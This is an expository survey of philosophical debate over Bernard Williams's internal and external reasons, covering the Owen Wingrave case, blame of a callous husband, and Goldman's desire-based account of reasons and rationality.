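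### Other ways of coming to see a reason

Several critics deny that Owen needs an existing motivation to deliberate from. Perhaps reason itself could move him. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, distinguishes two doubts about this. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, describes the first, *content scepticism*, as the view that reason by itself gives no substantive guidance about what to choose. On Hume's classic version, desires set our ends and reason only identifies the means. The second, *motivational scepticism*, is doubt about whether reason can move anyone.

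Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism always rests on content scepticism. Suppose reason did require people to uphold their family's traditions. A rational person would then be moved by that requirement, and Owen's indifference would show only that he was not fully rational. So his indifference cannot establish that reason makes no such requirement of him. A sceptic would have to show that on other grounds.

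Williams accepted much of this, and later wrote that he had "no basic disagreement" with Korsgaard's paper on the point. If everyone has a capacity for practical reason that would, when properly exercised, lead them to be moved by some consideration, he counts that capacity as part of everyone's motivational set. The consideration is then an internal reason for everyone. He even described Kant as believing only in internal reasons. But he would not grant without argument that rational deliberators are committed to morality, and Korsgaard went on to offer her own argument for that. Her objection means that thinking about motivation alone cannot rule out universal reasons, but it does not establish that there are any.

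McDowell suggests instead that a person can come to consider a matter correctly without reasoning his way there. Someone with a good upbringing sees certain things as reasons without having been argued into it. Without that upbringing, a person may need what McDowell calls "something like conversion", after which he can see that he had the reason all along. McDowell is challenging Williams's step from "considering the matter correctly" to "deliberating correctly".

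An internalist can ask how such a conversion differs from simply being changed. As Sobel observes, radical brain surgery could give someone an interest in counting blades of grass, but we would not say he had a reason before the operation to count them. McDowell has an answer, because he thinks conversion can bring a person to see things as a virtuous person does. But then the virtuous person, not Owen, sets the standard of correctness. Williams objected that when we state someone's reasons, we should be saying "something special about" that person, not merely applying a general value judgment to him.

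In his original paper, Williams assumed that people who insist on external reasons are accusing the person who ignores them of irrationality, and he called this accusation "bluff". He later conceded to McDowell that singling out the word "irrational" was a mistake. A defender of external reasons can therefore say that Owen reasons perfectly well but fails to see something that matters. This makes the position easier to hold, but its defender can no longer accuse Owen of an error in reasoning.

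The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elijah Millgram's suggestion that new experiences, especially unexpected pleasures, can reveal reasons for action that do not depend on what a person previously wanted or was disposed to do, much as they can reveal reasons for belief. If Owen had to spend a week in barracks and unexpectedly loved the companionship, he might well say that he had always had a reason to go.

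Williams can agree in many such cases. If Owen already wanted companionship, he was wrong about where to find it, and sound deliberation excludes false beliefs. Even if he did not want it, he may have been disposed to enjoy it, and on a broad view of the motivational set that disposition could count. The case is harder if barracks life creates a taste that nothing in Owen prepared him for. An internalist will probably say that he acquired a reason in the barracks and had none beforehand. That is reasonable, but someone who shares Millgram's view of experience need not accept it.

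Millgram's suggestion draws on a broader comparison with belief. A husband has reason to believe that his wife is unfaithful if the evidence shows it, however much he wants to believe otherwise. If reasons for belief do not depend on desires, it seems arbitrary to insist that reasons for action do. Some internalists reply that only people who care about truth form beliefs at all. Others say that belief aims at truth while action aims at satisfying a desire, but this claim about action is close to what their opponents deny.

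### Must a reason be able to explain action?

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon reject the link between reasons and motivation. On their view, a reason is something that counts in favour of something else, and whether it does so is not a fact about what would move anyone. In *Rational Internalism*, Asarnow classes both as *primitivists*, who hold that facts about reasons cannot be analysed in other terms. When Williams asks what Owen would come to believe, a primitivist can answer that Owen would believe the tradition counts in favour of enlisting, and can add that there is nothing more informative to say. Parfit supports the general view with a case about a person's own future agony, where it seems much more obvious that there is a reason than it does in Owen's case.

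Primitivists can also answer another of Williams's arguments. Many people who believe in external reasons would say that Owen's family are wrong and that a tradition of soldiering is no reason to enlist. Williams points out that the family's words should still mean the same as they do in a true statement about external reasons. Yet the family almost certainly do not mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that statements about external reasons mean something like that. Primitivists don't think so, and can say that the family understand what a reason is but have mistaken the tradition for one.

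Internalists can fairly ask how saying that Owen has a reason to enlist differs from saying that it would be better if he did. Williams suspects that claims about external reasons often mean only that it would be better if the person acted that way. If the primitivist cannot explain the difference, it is hard to know what the family have added by calling the tradition a reason *for Owen*. But this is a demand for an explanation, and someone who regards "counting in favour" as a basic notion will think that explanations have to stop somewhere.

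Sobel attacks the same link from the opposite side. He is a *subjectivist*, meaning that he thinks a person's own motivational set is what makes something a reason for that person. So he shares what he takes to be the spirit of Williams's view, but he argues that the requirement that reasons be able to explain action gives it no support. He considers three things that the requirement might mean:

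- The person could possibly do the act. This is plausible, but Owen could enlist, so it excludes nothing that Williams wants to exclude.
- The person could possibly do the act because the consideration moved him. This is still too weak, because brain surgery might bring it about that family tradition moved Owen.
- The consideration could move the person by way of sound deliberation from his actual motivational set. This excludes external reasons, but only because it is the very thesis that Williams wants to prove.

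Sobel then argues that subjectivists should drop the requirement. He calls a reason *fragile* if a person has it but would lose it while becoming ideally informed. The reason to try the taste worth having only once may even be *super-fragile*, since nobody can have the reason and be moved by it at the same time. An ideal adviser could still recommend the taste, so a subjectivist can say there is a reason to try it, but Williams would have to classify that reason as external.

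On Finlay's reading, Williams would probably reply that the person does not really have these reasons, because the unknown facts are too remote from anything the person could use to explain his own actions. The dispute then depends partly on how we talk about reasons. Sobel points out that people do say "I had a reason all along" about things they could not have known at the time. Williams allows that people can have reasons they do not know about, so it is awkward for him to exclude some merely because they would be hard to discover.

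Dropping the requirement would not help Owen's family, however, because a subjectivist would still say that the tradition gives Owen no reason to enlist unless enlisting would serve something he cares about. Sobel distinguishes two possibilities: what an informed person would be moved to do might determine what his reasons are, or it might only be a sign of them. In American folklore, a groundhog that retreats into its hole on 2 February is a sign of six more weeks of winter, but nobody thinks the groundhog causes the cold. Williams's formula is compatible with the second possibility, and so with the view that something other than our motivations makes things into reasons. Sobel thinks the real dispute is about what makes something a reason, and that the argument about explanation has distracted philosophers from it.

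Asarnow tries to keep a link between reasons and the explanation of action without making anyone's reasons depend on what would move them. He starts from a distinction Davidson draws. A waiter filling a glass may notice that the customer is a celebrity, and this may make her hand tremble, but she pours because she believes the glass is empty and wants to fill it. Noticing the celebrity also helps to cause the movement of her hand, but only that belief and desire make sense of pouring as something to do on purpose. Davidson calls this relation *rationalisation*.

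Roughly, Asarnow's principle is that if a fact is a reason for someone to do something, then recognising that fact would make sense of doing it. This can be true even if the person would not recognise the fact, or care about it, however well he deliberated. So the principle allows that the Roman emperor Caligula, who in the philosophers' example wants to do immoral things, has reasons to respect other people. It also allows that Owen has a reason to enlist, provided that someone who believed in the family tradition could see the point of enlisting. But it does not imply that he has one, because a state of mind can make sense of an action that there is no reason to do, as the drinker's does.

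Asarnow's principle may be less neutral than it looks. Humeans hold that a belief never makes sense of an action without a desire. If they are right, Owen's belief about his ancestors cannot by itself make sense of enlisting, so by Asarnow's principle the fact about his ancestors cannot by itself be a reason to enlist. We would have to add something, and if we add the fact that Owen wants to honour his ancestors, he must actually want to. Asarnow could reply that judging an action to be good may also make sense of it, either because the judgment is itself a kind of motivating attitude or because no such attitude is needed. So his principle leaves room for external reasons only if value judgments can make sense of actions.

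It is also a problem for the idea that reasons are facts that explain why an action would be good, which was one way to resist Williams on Finlay's reading. Someone might start the car because she wants to go to the hardware shop. Her desire and her belief about the car make sense of this, even if she has no view about whether going is good. If reasons concern goodness but making sense of an action doesn't, it is harder to explain why recognising a reason should always make sense of acting on it. Asarnow prefers a theory on which reasons are the starting points of sound reasoning, which may begin from beliefs about objective values as well as from desires.

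### What follows on each reading

On the usual reading, the argument does not refute external reasons, because it depends on a premise about rationality, motivation or reasons that opponents can deny without contradicting themselves. Cohon, who rejects the argument, still thinks that defenders of external reasons must find considerations that would move anyone who was well informed and thinking rationally, whatever that person wanted, and must explain what mistake an unmoved person is making. Parfit, Scanlon and McDowell would reject part of this, since they do not think that someone who misses a reason must have reasoned badly.

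On Finlay's reading, the argument is much harder to fault once we grant that a reason is an explanation of what the person would be moved to do after sound deliberation. It then rules out the view, which Finlay attributes to Thomas Nagel and Stephen Darwall, that people can recognise their reasons without any information about their own psychology. But it ties reasons only to dispositions in the broadest sense, not to desires, so it does not establish the Humean theory of reasons. If every rational person had a disposition that sound deliberation would turn into concern for others, everyone, including the callous joker, would have an internal reason to be considerate. Williams doubted that such a disposition exists, but his argument about Owen does not rule it out.

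## The husband who does not care: criticism and blame without a reason

It is easier to accept that Owen Wingrave has no reason to join the army than that a cruel person has no reason to be kinder. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her because she is his wife, and he answers that he does not care. His critic tries other considerations, but none moves him. He knows the facts and makes no mistake in his reasoning. No sound deliberative route leads from his motivational set to treating her better, so on Williams's account he has no reason to.

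The husband who does not care is rare, like the patient who does not care about his health. Most husbands want something that kindness would help them get, such as a peaceful home or their children's affection.

### What the critic can still say

On Williams's theory, the critic can truly call the husband ungrateful, inconsiderate, selfish, sexist and brutal, and say that it would be better if he were nicer to his wife. The critic only cannot truly say that he has a reason to be nicer. An internalist who also wants to call his conduct wrong has to reject moral rationalism, the view that people have a reason not to do what is wrong.

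In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon objects that Williams cannot keep the other criticisms of the husband if he denies that the husband has a reason to treat his wife better. To call him inconsiderate is to say that he lacks something, which seems to be the ability to see that her feelings are such a reason. Nobody thinks Owen is deficient for not caring about family tradition, and the obvious explanation is that the tradition gives him no reason to enlist.

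An internalist can reply that people may fail to notice something without overlooking a reason they have. Someone with no sense of humour misses what is funny about jokes, but may have no reason to go to a comedy club. Similarly, the husband may be blind to what matters about his wife, and being like that may be very bad, even if he has no reason to change. This reply explains how he can be deficient, but an internalist still has to explain why we hold his cruelty against him when we do not hold it against people that they have no sense of humour.

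### Hope, bluff and "it would be better"

Many people will still insist that the husband has a reason to be nicer. Williams gives three accounts of what they may be doing.

The husband's critics may be making an *optimistic internal reason claim*. They hope that something in his motivational set, perhaps something he has forgotten or never noticed, would lead him to treat his wife better if he thought about it properly. If they are right, he has an internal reason. This hope is often sensible, because people are poor judges of their own motivations and the critics may have no way to find out except by trying.

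They may instead be bluffing. Given Williams's later concession about the word "irrational", it may be best to say that the bluffer pretends the husband has made a mistake he could be brought to recognise.

Or they may mean only that it would be better if he were nicer. Williams agrees, but thinks this claim is not about the husband's reasons.

Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, applies this last account to whole societies. Suppose reformers insist that the men of a distant society have a decisive reason to stop beating their wives, but these men could not reach that conclusion from where they are now. According to Williams, the reformers can only mean that the world would be better if the beatings stopped, though they can also hope that the reasons will become accessible later.

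Wilson thinks Williams should have allowed more than this. On her view, a reason that one person urges on another must belong to somebody's motivational set, but that somebody can be the speaker. A critic who says the husband has a reason implies that the critic would be moved by it in the husband's place, or that people like the husband generally could be. This makes the critic's statement true and explains why it seems natural to blame the husband. But Owen's family could defend their own claim in the same way, since the tradition would certainly move them. Wilson accepts that appeals to family tradition and to moral principles have the same epistemic standing, though she thinks moral principles are the right thing to appeal to when morality is at stake. Her account is therefore not enough to show that the husband's critic is right in a way that Owen's family are not.

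Some people also mean literally what they say. They know that the husband does not care and are not trying to intimidate him, but they think that his wife's misery is a reason for him to stop. Williams has to say that these people are mistaken, and to show this he needs his general argument against external reasons.

### How blame can create a reason

Blaming someone normally seems to imply that he had a reason to act differently. Williams, quoted in Gardner's *Why Blame?*, says we think we can blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motivation to be concerned about her. If blame implies a reason, that reason must be external here, and if there are no external reasons, "there is something suspect about blame". Ng (2022) describes the same conflict in *Blame Without Reasons*: if we could blame people only for ignoring reasons that their own motivations gave them, we could blame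 far fewer people than we ordinarily think.

Gardner replies that blame does not always involve external reasons. For example, we can tell a traveller who wanted to catch the last train home that he has only himself to blame for missing it. That is true, but the husband's case is different because he is not neglecting anything he wants. Gardner also replies that there are external reasons, but he assumes this without argument.

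Williams's solution is that some blame is *proleptic*, which means that it treats something as already true in a way that can help to make it true. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, gives the example of parents who lend their car to a teenage son and tell him that they trust him, although they do not fully trust him yet. Their show of trust may make him more trustworthy. Tsai also works out in detail how blame can do something similar. Applied to the husband, the process goes like this:

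1. The husband does not care about his wife's feelings, but he does want the respect of people he respects, including a certain friend.
2. The friend finds out how he has been behaving and blames him, speaking as if he had a reason to treat her better.
3. The friend's anger makes him realise what the friend expects of him, and that he may lose the friend's respect.
4. Because he wants to keep it, he can now reach the conclusion to treat his wife better by sound deliberation, which gives him an internal reason to do so.
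5. As he gets used to treating her better, he may begin to care about her feelings for their own sake.

Bagley quotes a passage in which Williams grants that it may not have been true that the person had a reason to act otherwise, but adds that "in a way it has now become true". Advice can also create the motivation it appeals to, but Tsai points out that advice concerns the future, so the adviser's statement may be true by the time the person acts. Blame concerns the past, and nothing the friend says now can give the husband a reason he lacked last year.

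The husband may have had a reason to behave better even before anyone blamed him. He wanted his friend's respect all along, and Williams allows that people can have reasons they do not know about. If the friend was bound to find out, that desire arguably gave the husband such a reason, and blame would only have revealed it. Blame creates a reason only if he would otherwise have lost nothing he cared about by behaving as he did.

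Most blame does not need this mechanism. In what Tsai calls the standard case, the person already cares about the relevant consideration but has been careless or weak-willed. For example, someone who values his colleagues' privacy but walks into an office without knocking needs only a reminder.

### Kindness for the sake of a friend's good opinion

At the fourth step, the husband is kind to his wife because he wants his friend to think well of him. Tsai calls this kind of concern a moral second-best and compares it with the way children learn to share. At first they share to avoid having to sit alone for a while, and later, with luck, because sharing is fair. The fifth step is therefore a hope that the husband will develop in a similar way, which a grown man may or may not do.

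Bagley doubts that the fourth step gives the husband the kind of reason we want him to have when we blame him. A pupil who wants the star quarterback's approval has a reason to wear the school colours on game day, whether or not the quarterback is justified in expecting it. The husband's new reason is of this kind, and it resembles the reason that fear would give him. Bagley observes that we often feel insulted when someone apologises by saying that he would not have done it if he had known how much it bothered us. Someone who apologises this way treats our grounds for complaint as irrelevant. Similarly, the husband's wife would presumably want him to see that he has hurt her, but he could satisfy his friend completely without seeing that.

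Proleptic blame can also look manipulative. A mugger can openly say "Your money or your life," but a friend who said "Comply with my moral expectations or lose my respect" would probably get nowhere, because this kind of influence works best when it is left unstated. Tsai does not call proleptic blame manipulation or coercion, but argues that it comes closer to both the more it depends on a person's need for respect, and so comes closest when that person shares few of our values. This seems a minor objection in the husband's case, given what he is doing to his wife. It is more troubling when the people doing the blaming are less obviously right.

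### A husband who does not want respect either

If the husband does not want anyone's respect, the friend's blame cannot give him a reason in this way. Tsai doubts that blame could affect such a person at all. Williams accepts this, and suggests that we eventually stop blaming such people and come to see them as hopeless or dangerous. This seems backwards, since it implies that the husband can escape blame by caring even less.

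Bagley defends a similar verdict without assuming that all reasons are internal. Bagley's main example is from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox has driven his wife Margaret's sister out of the house for having a lover, although he once had a mistress himself, and he now refuses to let the sisters spend a night together in his cottage. Margaret furiously demands that he see the connection between the two affairs. He accuses her of blackmail. She then stops being angry and decides to leave him.

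Margaret's anger is what Bagley calls *addressed blame*. It demands that Henry recognise what he has done, so it makes sense only while sound deliberation could lead him to do so. If she still cared about his recognition after that point, she would give him power over her. But there are other kinds of blame. Margaret can still reject Henry, and people can feel contempt for someone like the husband, which Bagley regards as a more severe form of blame. So the husband does not escape condemnation by caring less, even though people stop appealing to him.

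Bagley says that addressed blame would also be odd if the offender were certain to agree once he thought about it, because he would then need help or information, not hostility. Addressed blame suits people who could soundly reach either conclusion. The blamer hopes they will agree, but is ready to oppose them if they don't. De Mesel objects that this does not explain the hostility, because having no reason to respond favourably to someone is not in itself a reason to be hostile.

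### Whether the husband deserves blame

Even if the friend's blame works, its good effects do not show that the husband deserved it, since a scolding might also improve a man who had done nothing wrong. Tsai agrees that effects do not justify blame, and notes that blame often works only if the person blamed thinks it is justified.

Gardner distinguishes blame, which is an attitude, from *reproach*, which is expressing that attitude to the person blamed. We can judge reproach by what it achieves, but we judge attitudes by whether they fit their objects, so we should blame the blameworthy just as we should admire the admirable. The friend may be right to blame the husband and also right to say nothing, for example because the husband would take it out on his wife. Williams's mechanism explains why it can be useful to reproach the husband as if he had a reason, but not why he deserves blame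 for what he did before anyone spoke to him.

Russ Shafer-Landau uses the fairness of blame to argue for external reasons. It would be unfair to blame people for failing to do what they had no reason to do. But we can fairly blame some people for cruelty even though nothing in their motivational sets opposed it. So these people must have had reasons not to be cruel that did not depend on their motivations.

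Internalists can deny that it is fair to blame people like the husband. If he could not come to care by any sound route, perhaps he lacked the capacity to respond to his wife's feelings, and it seems unfair to blame someone for an incapacity. But he might have an excuse and still have a reason to treat her better, just as someone who cannot read has a reason to obey a warning notice and an excuse for ignoring it. It is also unclear that the husband lacks any relevant capacity. He is able to speak kindly to his wife but has no wish to, and not caring is not normally an excuse, even for a thief who cared very little about the owner.

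Nomy Arpaly's account of blame gives internalists a better way to resist the argument, because it lets them deny that we can blame someone only if he had a reason he ignored. Arpaly thinks that people are blameworthy when they do wrong out of ill will or a lack of good will, where good will is roughly concern for what matters morally. On this view, we blame the husband for his indifference, and we need not also show that his own motivations gave him a reason to act differently.

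Arpaly often describes good will as responsiveness to moral reasons, so an internalist who borrows her account has to redescribe good will, perhaps as responsiveness to things like other people's pain. The internalist must also give up the link between blame and reasons that made Williams find blame obscure. That seems worth giving up, since the internalist can then say that the husband deserves blame without pretending he had a reason. This does not fully answer the complaint about capacity, because the husband may not be able to acquire the concern he lacks. But if blame is a response to the attitude his conduct expresses, it is less obvious that he must have been able to change that attitude to deserve blame.

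### Understanding the husband from his own point of view

Queloz argues that Williams's theory explains people's reasons from what Williams called the *ethnographic stance*, and is not a rule for deciding what to do. On this reading, the theory does not tell the husband that he may carry on, though it can sound as if it does. An ethnographer who lives among strangers can learn to think as they do, and work out what they would count as a reason, without coming to share those reasons. Queloz compares this to an actor who plays the enraged Menelaus but does not stay enraged after the performance.

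People who ask what to do take the *deliberative stance*, in which they often do not notice their own motivations, as the comparison with eyes suggested. Queloz claims that statements about reasons have different truth conditions in the two stances, and that these conditions depend on people's motivations only in the ethnographic stance.

Queloz does not discuss the husband, but on this reading, to say that he has no reason to be nicer is to say that if we imagine his outlook from the inside, we find nothing that could make his wife's suffering matter to him. This explains why he is unmoved, but it does not permit or excuse his behavior. He could not use it to win an argument with his wife about how he should treat her, because that argument is about what he should do, not why he is unmoved.

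It is less clear whether a critic can now truly say that the husband has a reason. Queloz describes the deliberative stance as one in which people work out their own reasons, whereas the critic is talking about someone else's. The critic's statement is still false if made from the ethnographic stance, but it may be true if it can be made from the deliberative stance, in which case Williams and Scanlon disagree much less than they seem to.

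The critic can also take the ethnographic stance towards herself, and may then worry that her sympathy for the wife is just one more motivation she happens to have. Queloz replies that some explanations of our values strengthen our confidence in them. Williams tried to show, for example, that valuing truth for its own sake serves needs people have anyway. If the critic found that a concern for others supported much else in her life, she would have good grounds to keep it. This would not give the husband a reason to acquire it, since his other motivations may not depend on it.

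Queloz also thinks internalism encourages respectful disagreement. When people's views reflect different motivations rather than confusion, we should address them as equals, not as children who have misunderstood the rules of a game. Queloz says the disagreement can be just as vigorous, though "respectful" may seem the wrong word for how to treat a man who torments his wife. Once it is clear that the husband is not confused, there is little point in explaining to him again that his wife is unhappy, and it is more useful to help her leave.

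## The tennis racquet and the radios: Goldman on desires, rationality and value

Williams says little about what makes deliberation sound, or about which of a person's many motivations can give rise to reasons. Goldman's *Reasons from Within* answers both questions, and two cases show what the answers must explain. In the first, a shop is selling a tennis racquet at a discount. This seems to be a reason to visit the shop for someone who plays tennis and needs a racquet, but not for someone who finds the game dull. In the second, which comes from the American philosopher Warren Quinn, a man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. It is much harder to believe that his disposition gives him a reason to turn on radios. A theory that ties reasons to motivations has to explain why the tennis player's motivation gives rise to a reason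 and the radio man's does not.

### Why the sale is a reason

Goldman's definition of an F reason, which the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also quotes, fits the sale if F is tennis. Because the player is tennis-minded, awareness of the sale would motivate her to go to the shop if she were rational. The person who finds tennis dull is not tennis-minded, so he has no such reason. The definition needs the word "because", since someone who loved bargains but not tennis might also be drawn to the shop, and this would not show that he had a tennis reason to go. The words "if she were rational" allow for a player who is too tired to feel enthusiastic. They also exclude one who wants this racquet only because she hasn't noticed that it is a child's size.

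The player's reason to go is the sale, not her desire for a racquet. When she wonders whether to go, she thinks about the price, which matters to her because she loves tennis. In Goldman's (2007) terms, a person's informed and coherent motivations *constitute* states of affairs as reasons. Buckland's *Reasons from Within*, a review with the same title as the book, describes Goldman's example of an alarm clock. Wanting to stay in bed is no reason to stay there, but the fact that you have a busy day ahead is a reason to get up. Goldman thinks this fact is a reason for you only because of the concerns that your appointments serve, though it can seem to be a reason for anyone with the same appointments, whatever they want, because it is a fact about the day.

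T. M. Scanlon draws the opposite conclusion from similar cases. Buckland, who sides with Scanlon here, imagines wanting a new mountain bike, reading about the latest models and comparing their features. The features are reasons to buy one, and the desire seems to add nothing to them. Goldman can agree that the desire is not a further reason. He and Scanlon disagree about whether the features would still be reasons for someone with no concern that a bike would serve. The example can't settle this, because the person in it has such a concern.

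### What the radio man lacks

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add details to Quinn's case so that the man acts intentionally and not by reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but he will stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives. Quinn allows that the man's state may help explain why he turns on a particular radio, but says "it does not make the act sensible".

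Goldman agrees that the man has no reason to turn on radios, because his disposition is isolated. It does not belong to any broad area of concern, and nothing else he cares about depends on it. If he repaired radios for a living and needed to test them, turning them on would serve such a concern, and he would have a reason to do it. Goldman thinks this gives his theory an advantage over Mark Schroeder's rival desire-based theory, which allows that even whims give people reasons, though usually very weak ones.

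Quinn thinks the man lacks the thought that turning on radios is good in some way or leads to something good. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a feeling. They argue that people have a reason to do something only if it would be rational for them to believe, on reflection, that they have one. If the radio man reflects, he finds that he does not enjoy turning on radios and that it benefits nobody. The mere fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. But Smithies and Weiss think he would have some reason to turn radios on if he felt attracted to doing so for its own sake, even if he believed it had no value.

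Smithies and Weiss say the same about Donald Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. He has a reason to drink it, but the prospect of being sick is a much stronger reason not to. Goldman would say that he has no reason if the yen is isolated. The two sides partly mean different things by "reason". Smithies and Weiss ask what it is rational to do given one's limited information, so in their sense even Williams's drinker has a reason to drink the petrol. But they would still disagree with Goldman about a radio man who knew all the facts and felt an isolated attraction to radios. People's intuitions about him probably differ, and the case alone does not seem able to decide between the two views.

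### Rationality as information and coherence

Goldman's definition refers to what would motivate a rational person. To keep it from being trivial, he explains rationality in terms of information and coherence, and he doesn't use reasons to define either.

A rational person has the information relevant to her choice, though she doesn't have to know everything. She knows, for example, that the bottle contains petrol. She also knows what acting on her desire would be like, and whether it would frustrate some deeper concern.

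Besides being consistent, a coherent person resolves conflicts between her concerns, turns broad concerns into specific goals, takes the means to those goals, and coordinates her actions to achieve the best mix of satisfactions over time. If the tennis player spends her rent money on the racquet and loses her flat, she has probably acted irrationally, because she cares more about having a home. As Sinclair reports, Goldman thinks irrational people defeat their own most central concerns by what they do or fail to do.

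On this account, rationality does not require anyone to have any particular concern, even for his own future. Goldman also denies that people need reasons for their deepest concerns. A mother's concern for her child's welfare may give her a reason to want to live near a good school, but she needs no reason to be concerned about the child. *Reason Internalism* uses the same account against Elijah Millgram, Michael Smith, Christine Korsgaard and John Searle, who have all proposed reasons that supposedly do not depend on desires. Goldman argues that each proposed reason either depends on some broad concern or does not exist.

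This standard is more definite than anything Williams offered, but Lillehammer's dilemma still applies to it, because it is unclear why people should be coherent if not for an external reason.

### The aims of belief and action

Goldman replies by comparing action with belief. Philosophers often say that truth is the *constitutive aim* of belief, meaning that a state of mind without this aim would not be a belief. Goldman explains the aim by natural selection, since organisms that store accurate information about their surroundings are better able to survive. Because belief aims at truth, a belief succeeds if it is true, and inconsistent beliefs are self-defeating because they cannot all be true. The aim also determines what counts as a reason for belief, namely evidence, which indicates what is true.

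Goldman thinks action has a natural aim too, which is to satisfy the desire that prompts it. This aim sets a standard of success, so wanting a racquet and refusing to take any steps to get one is self-defeating. Reasons for action are facts that indicate how to succeed, so they depend on the person's desires. He thinks there is no further question about why people should satisfy their deepest concerns, just as there is none about why they should believe what all the evidence supports.

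Evidence gives people reasons for belief regardless of what they want, so the comparison with belief can seem to favour Goldman's opponents. Brunero notes in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* that evidence does this even if belief aims at truth, because, as David Velleman points out, truth may be an aim of the person's cognitive system and not of the person.

Goldman can accept all of this. In his view, the two kinds of reason are alike because each indicates how to achieve a natural aim, and reasons for action depend on desires only because action aims to satisfy a desire. This seems a good reply to the charge that the comparison refutes him, but it relies heavily on his claim about what action aims at. Brunero notes that an externalist could say instead that action aims to promote value, and it is not clear what rules this out.

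The Notre Dame reviewer questions whether satisfying the desire behind an action is sufficient or necessary for the action's success. In an example from Daniel Bennett, an inexperienced gunman shoots at an enemy and misses badly, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman gets what he wanted, but his action fails. If he instead kills his enemy as planned, hoping to gain closure, but feels none, his action seems to have succeeded even though the desire behind it remains unsatisfied.

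Goldman could handle the pigs example by requiring that the desire be satisfied in roughly the way the person intended. He could also say that the second shooting succeeds as a killing but fails as an attempt to gain closure. These replies complicate his account but don't weaken it much.

Brunero raises a more serious problem, describing how he once deliberately kicked a garage door out of frustration with a household repair, knowing that this would hurt and leave a dent. Goldman can say that a desire to kick the door prompted the action. But then the kick was completely successful, because it satisfied that desire. Walking away would have been no more successful if a desire to walk away had prompted it. Yet Brunero obviously had more reason to walk away.

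Goldman replies that satisfying a shallow desire at the expense of a deeper one is self-defeating, and avoiding pain is presumably the deeper desire here. He compares this with holding inconsistent beliefs, and he refers to "the aim of maximal desire satisfaction". Brunero objects that this changes the aim. It is believable that someone who kicks a door is trying to satisfy the desire to kick it, but not that he is trying to satisfy his desires as a whole as fully as possible. The Notre Dame reviewer similarly asks whether people who care only about the desire of the moment stop being agents.

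The comparison with inconsistent beliefs does not seem to explain why the deeper desire should win. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the contradiction does not settle which one to give up. Similarly, if two desires conflict, at least one must go unsatisfied, but the conflict alone does not make it self-defeating to satisfy the shallower one. Goldman needs some independent explanation.

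Other critics doubt that natural aims can support any conclusions about what people should do. The biological function of sexual organs is reproduction, but few philosophers would infer that people ought to reproduce. Goldman, writing about sex, says that people need not share nature's purpose, so he needs to explain why they must share nature's purpose for action. Treating one natural function as binding and another as optional looks like a value judgment, which he was trying to avoid.

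Goldman might answer that people can escape the aim of reproduction but not the aim of action, because anyone who decides to ignore the aim of action will still be acting on some desire. This is plausible if the aim is to satisfy the desire that prompts the action, but not if it is to satisfy one's desires as a whole, since people often ignore that aim.

Critics also argue that if everyone who acts is bound to avoid self-defeat, this norm is objective enough to satisfy any objectivist. Goldman would reply that it is still subjective in his sense, because it comes from the nature of desire. But the norm would apply to people whatever they want, so he has to accept that not every norm varies with a person's particular desires.

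The rules of meaning may be another exception. Nobody discovers them as scientists discover facts about nature, yet they seem to bind all speakers, including those who do not care about language. Even someone who questions these rules has to follow them to express the question. Goldman says that social norms give reasons only to people who accept them, and that their prior motivations determine whether they do. This seems right about table manners but less so about meaning, because it is unclear how anyone could reject all the rules of meaning and still think in words. However, Goldman can distinguish breaking a rule from ignoring a reason. A comedian who misuses a word to get a laugh breaks a rule of meaning but may have no reason to follow it.

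### Central concerns and the weight of reasons

Goldman uses the idea of a central concern to explain the weight of reasons as well as irrationality. A reason is stronger the more central the concerns behind it are, and the more effectively the action can be expected to promote them. The sale is therefore a stronger reason for someone whose life revolves around tennis than for someone who plays twice a year, and stronger if her old racquet is broken than if it is nearly new. People who care only slightly about their future health likewise have only a weak reason to protect it. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that critics of Humean theories have long found such results unappealing, and that Goldman simply accepts them.

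Goldman says that central concerns are broader, meaning that they are more abstract and more connected with other concerns. The reviewer asks what sort of connections he means, and why being abstract or well connected should give a concern any authority. Goldman cannot say that central concerns are the ones a person would keep after making her desires coherent. That would be circular, because he appeals to central concerns to explain why incoherence is self-defeating.

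One way to help Goldman would be to treat the connections as causal. A concern would then be central to the extent that losing it would make other desires disappear. If the player stopped caring about tennis, she would probably also lose her desire for a racquet, her interest in the club and her plans for Saturday. If the radio man lost his disposition, nothing else about him would change. This explains the difference between the two cases without mentioning reasons.

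But addiction shows that it is not enough. An addict's craving may determine where he lives, whom he sees and how he spends his money, and many of his other desires would disappear with it. He may still think the craving is ruining his life. If so, it is hard to believe that he defeats *himself* whenever he resists the craving for the sake of a less connected desire.

Goldman also says that people usually judge the objects of their deeper desires to be good, and the addict may not judge the drug to be good. The reviewer replies that, on Goldman's account, a desire seems either to include such a judgment or to lack it. The judgment may therefore help to exclude the craving, but it does not rank two desires whose objects the person judges to be good.

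### Desire as a cluster of features

To see why Goldman gives evaluation this role, we need his account of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants some tea. She will typically make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of tea, find her mind returning to it and think that tea seems a good idea. Many theories of desire treat just one such feature as essential, and each has trouble with some cases:

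- **Action.** Perhaps to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one thinks will bring it about. But a nervous tennis player who thinks that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault may for that very reason serve that way, without wanting to double-fault.
- **Pleasure.** Perhaps it is to be disposed to take pleasure in the thing's seeming to happen. But many philosophers think that pleasure is an effect of satisfying desires, which would make it distinct from them.
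- **Goodness.** Perhaps it is to believe that the thing is good, or for it to appear good. But rats seem to want to get away from cats, and they probably do not represent anything as good.
- **Attention.** Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which a person's attention keeps turning to apparent reasons in favour of something. But someone who wants a team to win will also keep noticing news about the match, which is not a reason for it to win.

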